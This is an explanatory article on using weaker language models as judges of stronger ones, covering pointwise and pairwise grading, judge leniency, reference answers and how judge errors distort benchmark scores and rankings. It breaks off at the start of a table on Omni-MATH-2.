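# Weaker language models as judges of stronger ones: what their verdicts can show, and how to combine them

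## How one model grades another

A language model judge, also called the judge model or the judge, is a language model that grades the output of another model, called the evaluated model. Judges are used in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A short program can score multiple-choice questions by matching letters, but no such program exists for an essay, a legal memo or a piece of health advice, so benchmark builders now routinely use a judge for these. The judge is often less capable than the evaluated model, and it is then unclear how much its verdicts are worth.

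### What the judge receives and returns

The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists four inputs to a judge model: the output to grade, the type of evaluation, the criteria and, optionally, a reference. The judge returns a result, usually with an explanation and sometimes with suggestions for improvement. Both the inputs and the response are ordinary text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 open-ended, two-turn questions. The judge's instructions were to write a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format, so that a script could extract the number. The benchmark score is the average of these ratings.

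In pointwise judging, the judge sees one output and gives it a score. In pairwise judging, it sees two outputs for the same task and chooses the better one or declares a tie. In either type, the judge may also get a reference answer, which is a known correct answer or solution. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, describes uses of both types in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of the academic test Humanity's Last Exam, the judge only has to check whether the model's final answer matches the reference answer. For HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, it checks each reply against a list of criteria written by physicians, one criterion at a time. For GDPval-AA, which covers professional tasks, it gets the task and two anonymous submissions and must pick one without a reference answer. A judge that is good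 at matching answers may be bad at choosing between professional submissions.

Grading ten models pointwise takes ten scores per question, while comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons. Zheng and colleagues used single scores in their own comparison of model variants partly because they scale, though they worried that these would miss small differences. *PersEvalBench* (2026) had five judge models grade 403 matched pairs of responses, in which one response used the user's history appropriately and the other did not. On a scale from 1 to 5, the appropriate response got the strictly higher score in 63.0% of pairs, and 35.9% ended in a tie, which leaves about 1% in the wrong order. When the same judges saw both responses together, they picked the right one 89.0% of the time. Breaking the ties at random would raise the pointwise figure only to 81%, so direct comparison seems to reveal differences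 that separate scores miss.

Pairwise judging is not always better than pointwise scoring. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared judges' direct choices between responses with pairwise labels derived from their scores for the same responses, and found no significant difference. Many of the judges gave every response the same score, which makes every pair a tie. When a judge did vary its scores, pointwise judging could do better. On coherence, for example, Qwen 2.5 72B's scores reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.353 with the reference labels, compared with 0.245 for its direct choices.

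Pairwise judging also introduces an error, because the order of the two answers can change the verdict. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that pairwise judging separated models far more reliably than pointwise scores did, but that the answer shown first had an advantage. The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and count a win only if both verdicts agree. Pointwise scores and pairwise verdicts can also conflict. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give one output a 5 and another a 4, yet prefer the second when comparing them side by side.

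### Why benchmarks use judges

Model judges are meant to approximate human graders, who are slow and expensive. For the 80 questions of MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on six models from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and each new model requires more votes. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, compute how closely a text resembles a reference text, so they are of little use for open questions with many good answers.

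A model judge costs very little by comparison. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of a model that OpenAI released in July 2026, at $0.20 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $1.20 per million of output. If grading one answer takes 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, grading a thousand costs one dollar. The judge finishes the same afternoon and explains each verdict.

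Model judges were cheap, but many researchers also needed some evidence that their verdicts were good, which the 2023 MT-Bench paper provided. Zheng and colleagues had human graders and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, compare the same pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 81% of the time. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, GPT-4 matched the visitors' choices in 87% of cases. The finding that GPT-4 agreed with people as often as they agreed with each other became a standard argument for using model judges. It still shapes how people test them. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the established judge benchmarks and their recent successors prioritize raw agreement.

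The 85% figure, however, excludes ties, and the paper counted as a tie every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With ties included, agreement was 66%, compared with 63% between humans and 33% for random verdicts. Agreement was only about 70% when the two models were close in quality, and it approached 100% when one was much better. GPT-4 was also the strongest of the six models compared, so it was grading weaker models except when it graded its own answers. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes the practice as established especially for strong models scoring weaker ones. The 2023 result is therefore little evidence of how well a model can judge one stronger than itself.

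### How the judge came to be the weaker party

Price is one reason to use a weaker model as a judge. Artificial Analysis uses Luna, a version of GPT-5.6, to grade HLE-Diamond and several other tests. Its *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) gives Luna 51 points on the company's overall index, against 59 for Sol, the most powerful version, and 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Luna cost about 80% less per task than Sol. The index scores are for the highest reasoning setting, but Lunauses the medium setting when it grades.

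People most want a benchmark score when a model has just come out, when any judge with a track record is an older model. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) focuses on this case, in which it says the new model is likely better than the judge "in some ways". Paying for an expensive judge does not entirely solve the problem. The panel that grades GDPval-AA includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, although the same rulebook already lists the newer GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as judges for another test.

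A judged score depends on the judge as well as the dataset and the evaluated model, so evaluators who want to compare new results with old ones have a reason to keep an old judge. Artificial Analysis still grades HealthBench with GPT-4.1, to match OpenAI's original setup. It also used GPT-4o to grade Humanity's Last Exam until August 2026, when it switched that test and two others to Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, and that the largest increase was 2.7 points. This is only mildly reassuring about outdated judges, because the other tests in the index dilute any change, and because the judge had a reference answer to compare with on all three tests.

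A model's place on a leaderboard does not determine whether it is weaker as a judge, because it may have a reference answer to grade against. In the sense that matters here, a judge is weaker if it is right about the evaluated model's answers no more often than that model is right about the task. Dorner and colleagues use this condition for tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. Suppose a model answers half the questions on an exam correctly, and a small judge with the answer key grades 98% of those answers correctly. The judge might fail the exam without the key, but it is not weaker by this definition.

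A judge can also be weaker overall than the model it grades but stronger on some questions. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that a judge model graded other models' answers better on questions it had answered correctly itself than on those it had got wrong. Strengths differ by subject even between models that are far apart overall. Luna trails Claude Fable 5 by nine points on the index above, but according to OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, it is ahead of Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows. Suppose a model correctly answers 480 of 500 programming questions and 420 of 500 questions about Portuguese law, and its judge correctly grades 420 of the programming answers and 450 of the law answers. The judge is weaker overall, with 870 against 900, but stronger on law.

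### Definitions and a worked example

The notation follows Dorner and colleagues, with small changes. Each output has a true score s, which is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. The true score, or true label, comes from an answer key, an expert or a formal check. The judge gives a judge score ŝ in its place, also 1 or 0; some papers call it the proxy score. The same scheme covers pairwise judging, where s = 1 means that the evaluated model's answer really is the better one, and safety tests, where s = 1 means that the response is safe. For one judge and one evaluated model, three numbers describe how ŝ relates to s:

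- b is the evaluated model's true success rate, the average of s.
- p is the true positive rate, the share of correct outputs that the judge passes.
- q is the true negative rate, the share of wrong outputs that the judge fails.

The agreement rate is the share of outputs on which judge score and true score coincide. The judge is right on a share p of the correct outputs and a share q of the wrong ones, so

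agreement rate = bp + (1−b)q.

A judge is therefore weaker, in the sense above, when bp + (1−b)q is no greater than b. A judge that passed every answer unread would be right exactly when the model is right, so its agreement rate would be b. A weaker judge does no better than that on this measure.

The success rate that the judge reports is the average of ŝ. It includes the correct outputs that pass, bp, and the wrong outputs that pass, (1−b)(1−q). Subtracting the true rate b gives the judge bias:

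bias = (1−q)(1−b) − (1−p)b.

The first term is the share of all outputs that are wrong but pass, and the second is the share that are correct but fail. The two kinds of error offset each other in the bias, but both lower the agreement rate, so neither the bias nor the agreement rate determines the other. "Bias" here has its statistical meaning, an average error in one direction, whatever the cause. All of these quantities, including p and q, can change when the same judge grades a different model, because models make different mistakes and some are easier to spot.

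Suppose a lenient judge grades a model that is right 90% of the time (b = 0.90). The judge passes 96% of the correct answers (p = 0.96) but fails only 25% of the wrong ones (q = 0.25). These figures are invented, but the leniency is realistic. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) cites a comparison with human exam graders in which judge models tended to score leniently. On 1,000 answers, the judge does the following.

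| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 939 | 61 | 1,000 |

The judge accepts 864 of the 900 right answers and rejects 25 of the 100 wrong ones, so it is correct on 889 of the 1,000, or 88.9%. This is just below the model's own 90%, so the judge is the weaker of the two. Its verdicts put the model's success rate at 93.9%, which is 3.9 points too high. The formula gives the same gap: 0.75 × 0.10 − 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.039.

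An agreement rate of 88.9% looks respectable beside the 85% that established GPT-4's reputation as a judge, although the 85% measured agreement with people's preferences rather than correctness. A benchmark builder could easily accept such a judge and publish the 93.9% uncorrected. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most existing pipelines either treat judge scores as the truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections.

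Someone who sees only the 939 passes and 61 fails has three questions to answer. Is a single verdict evidence of whether that answer is correct? Is the resulting score accurate, or do such scores at least rank several models correctly? Would adding judges help if they tend to miss the same mistakes?

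## Grading answers to questions the judge cannot solve

A verdict on a single answer is good evidence if the judge could have answered the question itself, but often poor evidence otherwise. Without a reference answer, a judge can solve the question itself and compare answers, or it can check the given answer for mistakes. Both methods become unreliable on questions too hard for the judge, but they produce different errors.

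### How a judge goes wrong

One of the math questions in MT-Bench asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct answer is 3. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) shows that the benchmark's reference answer, written by GPT-4, makes a sign error, gets an area of 0 and concludes that the three points lie on a line. A judge that makes the same error in its own solution will fail every model that answers 3 and pass any model that also makes the error.

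A judge that grades only by comparing answers with its own fails every correct answer to the questions it gets wrong. It also fails most of the wrong answers to those questions, though it is right to do so only by luck, and passes the ones that share its mistake. This makes it a harsh judge, because its true positive rate p falls while its true negative rate q can stay high. If it can solve 70% of the questions, and each has only one correct answer, it will give a perfect model a score of 70%.

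Reading for mistakes tends to produce the opposite error. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much information a noisy channel can carry when its output power is limited. Two responses use the same textbook formula. One puts the output power where the signal power belongs and gets 0.79 bits. The other first subtracts the noise power and gets 0.5 bits, which is correct. A judge that does not know the difference between output power and signal power will find nothing wrong with either response and will probably pass both, which lowers q and leaves p high.

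### Questions the judge could and could not answer

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much a judge's grading depends on its own ability to answer the question. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench after correcting the reference answers. Six models, from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions. The researchers collected three human grades for each of the 1,200 responses and used them as the true labels. Graders were told to mark a response wrong if any part of it was wrong, and the researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges, so the researchers knew whether each judge had answered each question correctly itself.

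The study reports agreement as Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and random verdicts give a κ of about 0. Raw agreement percentages look much better. According to *Reliability without Validity*, a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a κ of only about 0.48. The table shows κ for pointwise judging in the study by Krumdick and colleagues, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

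| Judge | No reference, judge had been right | No reference, judge had been wrong | Expert reference, judge had been right | Expert reference, judge had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges did far worse on the questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right. Yi did poorly on both. The margins of error are wide, up to ±0.14 for GPT-4o, but the pattern fits what *Do Before You Judge* found with other models.

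Judges are worse at grading questions they get wrong mainly because they lack the correct answer, not because those questions are harder for anyone to grade. In the last two columns, the responses and human grades are the same as before and only the reference is new, yet most of the gap disappears. For GPT-4o, κ on the questions it had got wrong rises from 0.16 to 0.81.

Each judge also graded with its own answer as the reference, which forced it to grade by comparison. In pairwise judging, this raised GPT-4o's κ from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. The pointwise results are less clear. Llama's own wrong answers seemed to help it slightly, but the difference is within the margin of error. Judges also passed wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves, as one would expect if a model that makes a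 mistake when answering tends to miss it when grading.

A judge's overall agreement rate can hide poor grading on the questions it cannot solve. Suppose a judge can solve 80% of the questions in a benchmark, and it correctly grades 92% of the answers to those questions but only 55% of the answers to the rest. Its overall agreement rate is 84.6%, which looks fine. But the evaluated model may be better than its predecessors mainly on the hard 20%, where the judge does little better than chance.

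Correcting for chance does not solve the problem. Yi's overall κ without a reference was 0.38, although it was only 0.23 on the questions it had answered correctly and 0.18 on the others. The overall κ can be higher than both because a judge gets credit for passing more answers on easy questions than on hard ones. For example, a hypothetical judge might pass answers at random, 90% of them on easy questions and 20% on hard ones. If those are also the shares of answers that are correct, and there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the judge agrees with the true labels 75% of the time and has an overall κ of 0.49, even though its verdicts carry no information about which answers to a given question are correct.

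### Telling a right answer from a similar wrong one

JudgeBench, a test of judges, removes this kind of easy credit. Tan and colleagues started from the idea that a model that cannot answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They took hard questions with checkable answers from existing tests, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and kept only those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They then paired a right response with a wrong one to the same question. GPT-4o wrote both, so differences in style give a judge little help in telling which is right.

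The result is 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order swapped. It gets credit only if it picks the right response at least once and never picks the wrong one. Under this rule, many strong models of the time did only slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o was one of them, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the test is unfair to it because they selected questions on which it had made mistakes.

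Newer judges do much better. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right response in 96.4% of JudgeBench pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 95.6%, GPT-5.4 in 81.2%, GPT-4o in 66.7% and the small model Qwen 3 8B in 64.5%. These figures are not comparable with the original ones because the study used a more lenient method, taking one verdict per pair and leaving out ties.

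On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the same 21 judges all scored between 79% and 85%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth there by κ but twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge's agreement with human preferences was therefore a poor guide to its ability to spot a wrong answer.

The high scores suggest that judges can grade questions of this difficulty, but they do not show that judges can grade questions they cannot solve. The pairs come from questions at the limit of GPT-4o's ability in 2024, and the best models of 2026 can presumably solve most of them. Testing whether Claude Opus 4.6 can grade beyond its own ability would require questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. The JudgeBench procedure could produce such a set from any strong model, given hard enough questions and a way to check the answers.

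Asking the same judge again does not work well, because a judge can be wrong in the same way every time. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of AI agents that carry out transactions, cites a 2024 finding by Kamoi and colleagues that GPT-4 and Claude caught very few of the real errors in model responses, far fewer than people did, and that pooling repeated runs did not help. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when it regraded the same items, but on MT-Bench it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. It would have ranked among the best judges on repeatability alone.

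### Most judges err on the lenient side

A pointwise judge, which grades one answer at a time, usually passes an answer if it finds no mistake. *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges without a reference answer and reported their accuracy separately for right and wrong answers. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers for the harder tests, and GPT-3.5 wrote them for the easier ones.

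About half the answers to the algebra problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been correct about 50% of the time. Mistral 7B was correct 52% of the time and rejected only 3% of the wrong answers. Llama 3 70B was correct 61% of the time but rejected only 22% of the wrong answers. Even the best judge, Qwen3 30B-A3B, which was correct 78% of the time, accepted 43% of the wrong answers.

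A lenient judge's overall accuracy depends on how many of the answers are right. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 99% of the right answers and rejected 21% of the wrong ones. Its overall accuracy was 85% because most of the answers were right. On algebra problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, it accepted 93% of the right answers and rejected 22% of the wrong ones, but its overall accuracy was 40% because GPT-4o mini got most of the problems wrong. The judge was about equally bad at catching errors on both tests, though the 21% is a rough estimate because the ARC set has only 28 wrong answers.

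Gemma 3 12B was a harsh judge of answers to the same olympiad algebra problems. It rejected 66% of the wrong answers, three times as many as Llama, but also 39% of the right ones. A judge that often compared answers with its own wrong solution would produce roughly this pattern, though the results do not show how Gemma reached its verdicts.

Leniency is also common on a task that models do well. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had each model judge all the feedback. Human experts had labeled all the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

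Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge can miss most of it and still agree with the experts on most of the feedback. A typical judge, with about the same rates as the invented one in the earlier example (p = 0.96 and q = 0.25), agrees with the experts on 90.7% of the feedback, but passing everything unread would give 92.5% agreement. The exception among the 14 judges was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback and passed 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge. Its agreement rate is about 81.5%, so choosing a judge by agreement rate would mean rejecting the one that catches the most invalid feedback.

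By the same numbers, a piece of feedback has a 92.5% chance of being valid before any grading. If the typical judge passes it, the chance rises only to 94.0%, so a pass carries almost no information. A fail is more informative, raising the chance that the feedback is invalid from 7.5% to about 34%. About two out of three fails are still mistakes, because there is so much more valid feedback to misjudge. A fail from such a judge is therefore a reason to have a person look at the output.

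A simple model from *Judging the Judges* (2024) separates a judge's ability from its leniency. With probability c, the judge applies the grading criterion properly and is right. Otherwise it ignores the criterion and passes the answer with probability d, whatever its quality. This gives

p = c + (1−c)d and q = c + (1−c)(1−d).

Adding the two equations gives c = p + q − 1, and d follows from either one. For p = 0.96 and q = 0.25, c is 0.21 and d is about 0.95. The judge's verdicts look as if it had properly checked about a fifth of the outputs and passed 95% of the rest. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, c is 0.37 and d is 0.74, so it is more able and less lenient. The equations are a crude model, since they assume that c is the same for right and wrong answers. The results of Krumdick and colleagues also suggest that c varies a lot between questions, and is close to zero for some judges on questions they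 cannot answer.

Stronger models are not always better judges. Bi and colleagues found that judging and problem-solving ability rise together on MATH, but two Qwen3 models judged very well with only average problem-solving scores. Jain and colleagues found that some high-ranking models wrote good feedback but were poor at catching bad feedback. A judge that can solve a question can reach a correct verdict, but it still has to check the answer, and a lenient judge may skip that step.

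### Giving the judge the answer

The main remedy is to give the judge information it lacks, such as a correct reference answer. The judge then only has to decide whether two answers match, rather than solve the question itself. A correct reference can matter more than the choice of judge. In *No Free Labels*, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 68%. But as a pointwise judge with expert references, Qwen reached an overall κ of 0.63, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with its own answers as references. A second set of grading instructions gave almost the same figures.

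The small judge's lead shrinks in pairwise judging. On F1, another measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, Qwen scored 0.85 with expert references, while GPT-4o scored 0.82 without references and 0.86 with its own. Each pair contained one right and one wrong response, often from models of very different quality, which makes the pairs easier to judge without references.

These results are also partly circular, because the human graders saw the same expert references and had instructions to grade as if they were correct. A judge with the reference therefore has an advantage in matching the human grades. If a reference were wrong, the judge and the humans would make the same mistake, and the agreement figures would not reveal it. The experts had checked their references carefully, so this circularity probably accounts for little of the improvement.

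A wrong reference can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues edited the expert references to reach wrong answers in the same style, and compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o could answer. Averaged over the five judges, κ was 0.69 with the expert references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the edited ones. References from GPT-4o that people had checked and found correct gave 0.61, so a correct reference need not come from a human. The edited references mostly led judges to mark correct answers wrong. GPT-4o sometimes passed correct answers despite them. In one case, the reference swapped the definitions of two retirement products, annuities and individual retirement accounts, and GPT-4o pointed out the error and passed the correct response. None of the other judges did this.

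Wrong references are not rare in practice. The researchers checked 40 reference answers that judges had used for grading on MT-Bench, and 15 were either wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

Many tasks have no single correct answer to put in a key. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) use the broader term "privileged information" for anything that makes grading easier and that only the judge sees, such as a worked solution, a search result, a description of an image or a guideline for one task. A guideline for grading omelette recipes, for example, might be to check that the recipe mentions a splash of cold water, which the judge can do without knowing anything about omelettes.

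Zhou and colleagues tested guidelines on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 response pairs with known preferences. The guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4%. They raised the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 82.1% to 88.0%, almost matching Pro without guidelines. The gains were largest on difficult chat questions, where Flash improved from 63.5% to 77.2%.

These gains from guidelines would probably be smaller on a new benchmark. For the chat and safety questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro derived the guidelines from 20 rated responses in each subset and applied them to the whole subset. For the difficult chat and reasoning questions, the researchers wrote a guideline by hand. The judges may have partly learned how RewardBench assigns its labels, which would help less on other benchmarks.

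The results on Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, are more convincing, because human experts provided a reference answer for each question. Two models answered each question, and Zhou and colleagues compared the judges' ratings of the paired answers with the average of five human ratings. Giving the judges references, guidelines and image descriptions together more than doubled the correlation with the human average for both judges, and tripled it for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the hard questions. Both judges' ratings then correlated more strongly with that average than individual human raters' did. Reference answers helped most, adding more than 0.20 to the correlation, while image descriptions added at most 0.07 when there was no reference. The extra information also improved the human raters' results, though less than the models'.

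Privileged information did not remove every bias. A preference for longer responses could explain 73% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors without the information and 64% with it. A preference for its own responses could explain 43% without it and 45% with it. Benchmark builders therefore still have a reason not to let a model grade itself, even when they have good references.

This remedy requires someone to supply a correct reference. Spending an hour of expert time per question is feasible for 160 finance questions, and checking a model's answer takes less work than writing one from scratch. But whoever checks the answer must be able to tell whether it is right, which the judge could not do. Even with a correct reference, a judge can still grade answers wrongly, as one did on Omni-MATH-2, a later version of the olympiad set. References are also hardest to get for the questions that best separate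 the strongest models, because few people can answer them. Debate and critique, in which other models point out possible flaws to the judge, are meant to help when nobody has the answer.

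## How judge errors change scores and rankings

A judge can make many mistakes and still report the right score, because wrong passes and wrong fails can offset each other. Even when the scores are wrong, the ranking can be right if they are all off by about the same amount in the same direction. The accuracy of a ranking therefore depends more on how the judge's errors are spread across the models than on how many errors it makes. When two models are close, a slightly larger bias toward the weaker one is enough to swap their places.

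### Equal and unequal error rates

Rearranging the formula for the score that a judge reports shows how it depends on the model's true success rate b:

judge score = bp + (1−b)(1−q) = (1−q) + (p+q−1)b.

For the lenient judge in the earlier example (p = 0.96, q = 0.25), the judge score is 0.75 + 0.21b, where b is the share of answers the model gets right. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 93.9%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 91.8%. The judge ranks them correctly but shrinks a ten-point lead to about two points. The better model always gets the higher judge score as long as p and q are the same for every model and add up to more than 1.

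Suppose another model is right 88% of the time but makes more plausible mistakes, so the same judge rejects only 5% of its wrong answers. This model's judge score is 95.9%, two points higher than that of the model that is right 90% of the time.

Epidemiologists have studied the same problem since the 1950s. If a medical test misses more cases in one group of patients than in another, a comparison of the two groups is biased, even if the test is accurate overall. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies this to judge models and recommends validating a judge for the specific comparison being made, not in general. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction that works for one model may not work as well for the other.

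### How an accurate judge can reverse a ranking

Dorner and colleagues proved that a fairly accurate judge can put models in exactly the wrong order. Their example uses yes/no questions, with the judge's own answers as the answer key. Let x be the judge's accuracy, and suppose that every evaluated model is right wherever the judge is right. A model then matches the key in two situations:

- The judge is right, so the model is right too. This covers a share x of the questions.
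- The model is wrong. The judge must be wrong as well, and with only two possible answers they give the same wrong one. This covers a share 1−b.

The judge score is therefore 1 + x − b, which falls as the model improves. Here are the results for a judge that is right on 80 of 100 questions and two models that are right on 85 and 95.

| | Model right on 85 | Model right on 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (pass) | 80 | 80 |
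| Model right, judge wrong (fail) | 5 | 15 |
| Both wrong (pass) | 15 | 5 |
| Judge score | 95 | 85 |

A perfect model would score 80, the lowest possible here, and a copy of the judge would score 100. The judge's agreement rate is 80% for every model, so this rate doesn't reveal the problem.

The ranking depends only on the questions that the two models answer differently, because they get the same verdict on all the others. In this example, both models are right on the 80% of questions that the judge gets right, so the judge is wrong on every question where they differ. In general, a judge that grades against its own answers ranks the better of two models first only if it agrees with that model more often than with the other on the questions where they differ.

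With more than two options, the model and the judge can both be wrong but choose different answers. If a share g of a model's wrong answers coincide with the judge's, the judge score is x + g(1−b). The better model still scores lower, but by less. With g = 1/3, the weaker model gets 85% and the better one 81.7%. On open questions, where wrong answers seldom coincide, g is close to zero and every model scores about 80%, so the benchmark looks saturated even though the models differ.

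No real judge fits the assumption perfectly. Dorner and colleagues based it on earlier studies of classifiers, which found that a better classifier tends to be right almost everywhere a worse one is. Language models' strengths are more uneven, and a weaker judge can still be right on some of the questions that separate two stronger models.

Random errors do much less harm to rankings. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge for MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. The judge picked the correct option 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, and the ranking of models barely changed. When one model answers a question correctly and another doesn't, this judge marks the first model's answer correct 60% of the time and the second's 13%, because its errors are spread over three wrong options. A model with true accuracy b therefore gets a judge score of about 0.13 + 0.47b,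 so models at 85% and 95% appear at 53% and 58%. These scores are far too low and the gap is about half its true size, but with enough questions the order is right.

So a judge that is right 60% of the time can rank models better than one that is right 80% of the time. But real judges' errors cluster on the questions the judge cannot answer, rather than occurring at random, and those may be the questions on which strong models differ.

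### What an agreement rate guarantees

A judge's rate of agreement with the true labels limits how much it can bias a model's score, but the limit is too loose to be of much use. If the judge agrees with the labels on a share r of the model's answers, it is wrong on the other 1−r. At worst, these errors all raise the score or all lower it, moving it by 1−r.

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each of two models and grades 85 of each set correctly. The first model actually got 65 answers right and the second got 90. If all 15 errors on the first model's answers are wrong passes, that model scores 80. If all 15 errors on the second model's answers are wrong fails, that model scores 75 and ranks below the first, despite a true lead of 25 points.

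Without further assumptions, only models whose true scores differ by more than 2(1−r), where r is the judge's agreement rate, are certain to be ranked correctly. The required gap is 30 points at r = 0.85, the agreement rate that established GPT-4's reputation as a judge. Dorner and colleagues note that leading models often differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99% on each evaluated model.

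This worst case requires the judge to be lenient with one model and harsh with the other. If the judge's only errors were passing wrong answers, and its agreement rate were 85% for both models, both scores would rise by 15 points and the order would still be correct. Most judges lean toward leniency, so their biases probably cancel to some extent in a comparison, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to work out how much.

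### Rankings by real judges

Dorner and colleagues also tested real models on MMLU. They used Llama 3 70B's answers, which were 79% accurate, as the key for ranking the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly distorted, though not fully reversed. They also used GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, to rank Claude Sonnet against hypothetical versions of it with some wrong answers corrected. That ranking was heavily distorted too. These tests used 2024 models and no reference answers, so they demonstrate the mechanism but not how often current judges fail in this way.

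In the more recent *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five newer models judge 4,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, each in both orders. Nine models from 2025 wrote the responses, and one visitor had voted on each pair. The table compares each judge with the voters. The nine models form 36 pairs of models, and a random ranking would put about 18 of them in the wrong order.

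| Judge | Agreement with single votes (κ) | Rank correlation with voters (Kendall) | Model pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku nearly reproduced the voters' ranking even though they often disagreed with individual votes. With only nine models, the rank correlations alone can't rule out random disagreement for any judge. But Han and Kim also compared the judges' scores with the votes company by company and found clearly systematic disagreement.

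Luna scored Anthropic's models 24.5 points higher than the voters did and Google's 11.4 points lower. The voters had put Anthropic's three models at the bottom and Google's two in first and fourth place, so Luna raised the lowest models and lowered some of the highest, as in the reversal example. Haiku and Flash-Lite had the opposite biases. They scored Anthropic's models 10 to 11 points lower than the voters did and Google's 13 to 16 points higher, which mostly widened the gaps in the voters' ranking instead of changing its order.

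A vote records one visitor's taste, so a judge that disagrees with the voters may still be right about quality. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain part of its result. The judges were mostly newer than the models they graded, so these results don't test weaker judges, but they do show that large biases that differ from model to model are still common in late 2026.

### Omni-MATH-2: a change of judge, a change of leader

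A reference answer makes judging much easier, but it does not guarantee a stable ranking. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) revised the 4,428 olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. A mathematician read all the problems twice. The team edited 647 of them and set aside 247 that were unsuitable for automatic grading, such as those that asked for a proof or depended on a missing image, which left 4,181 problems with exact answers.

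Five leading models of the time answered the questions. Two judges then graded the same answers against the same references. One was Omni-Judge, a small open model that the original benchmark's makers had trained for this task. The other was GPT-5 mini, a cheaper version of GPT-5.

| Evaluated model | Score by GPT-5 mini | Score by Omni-Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
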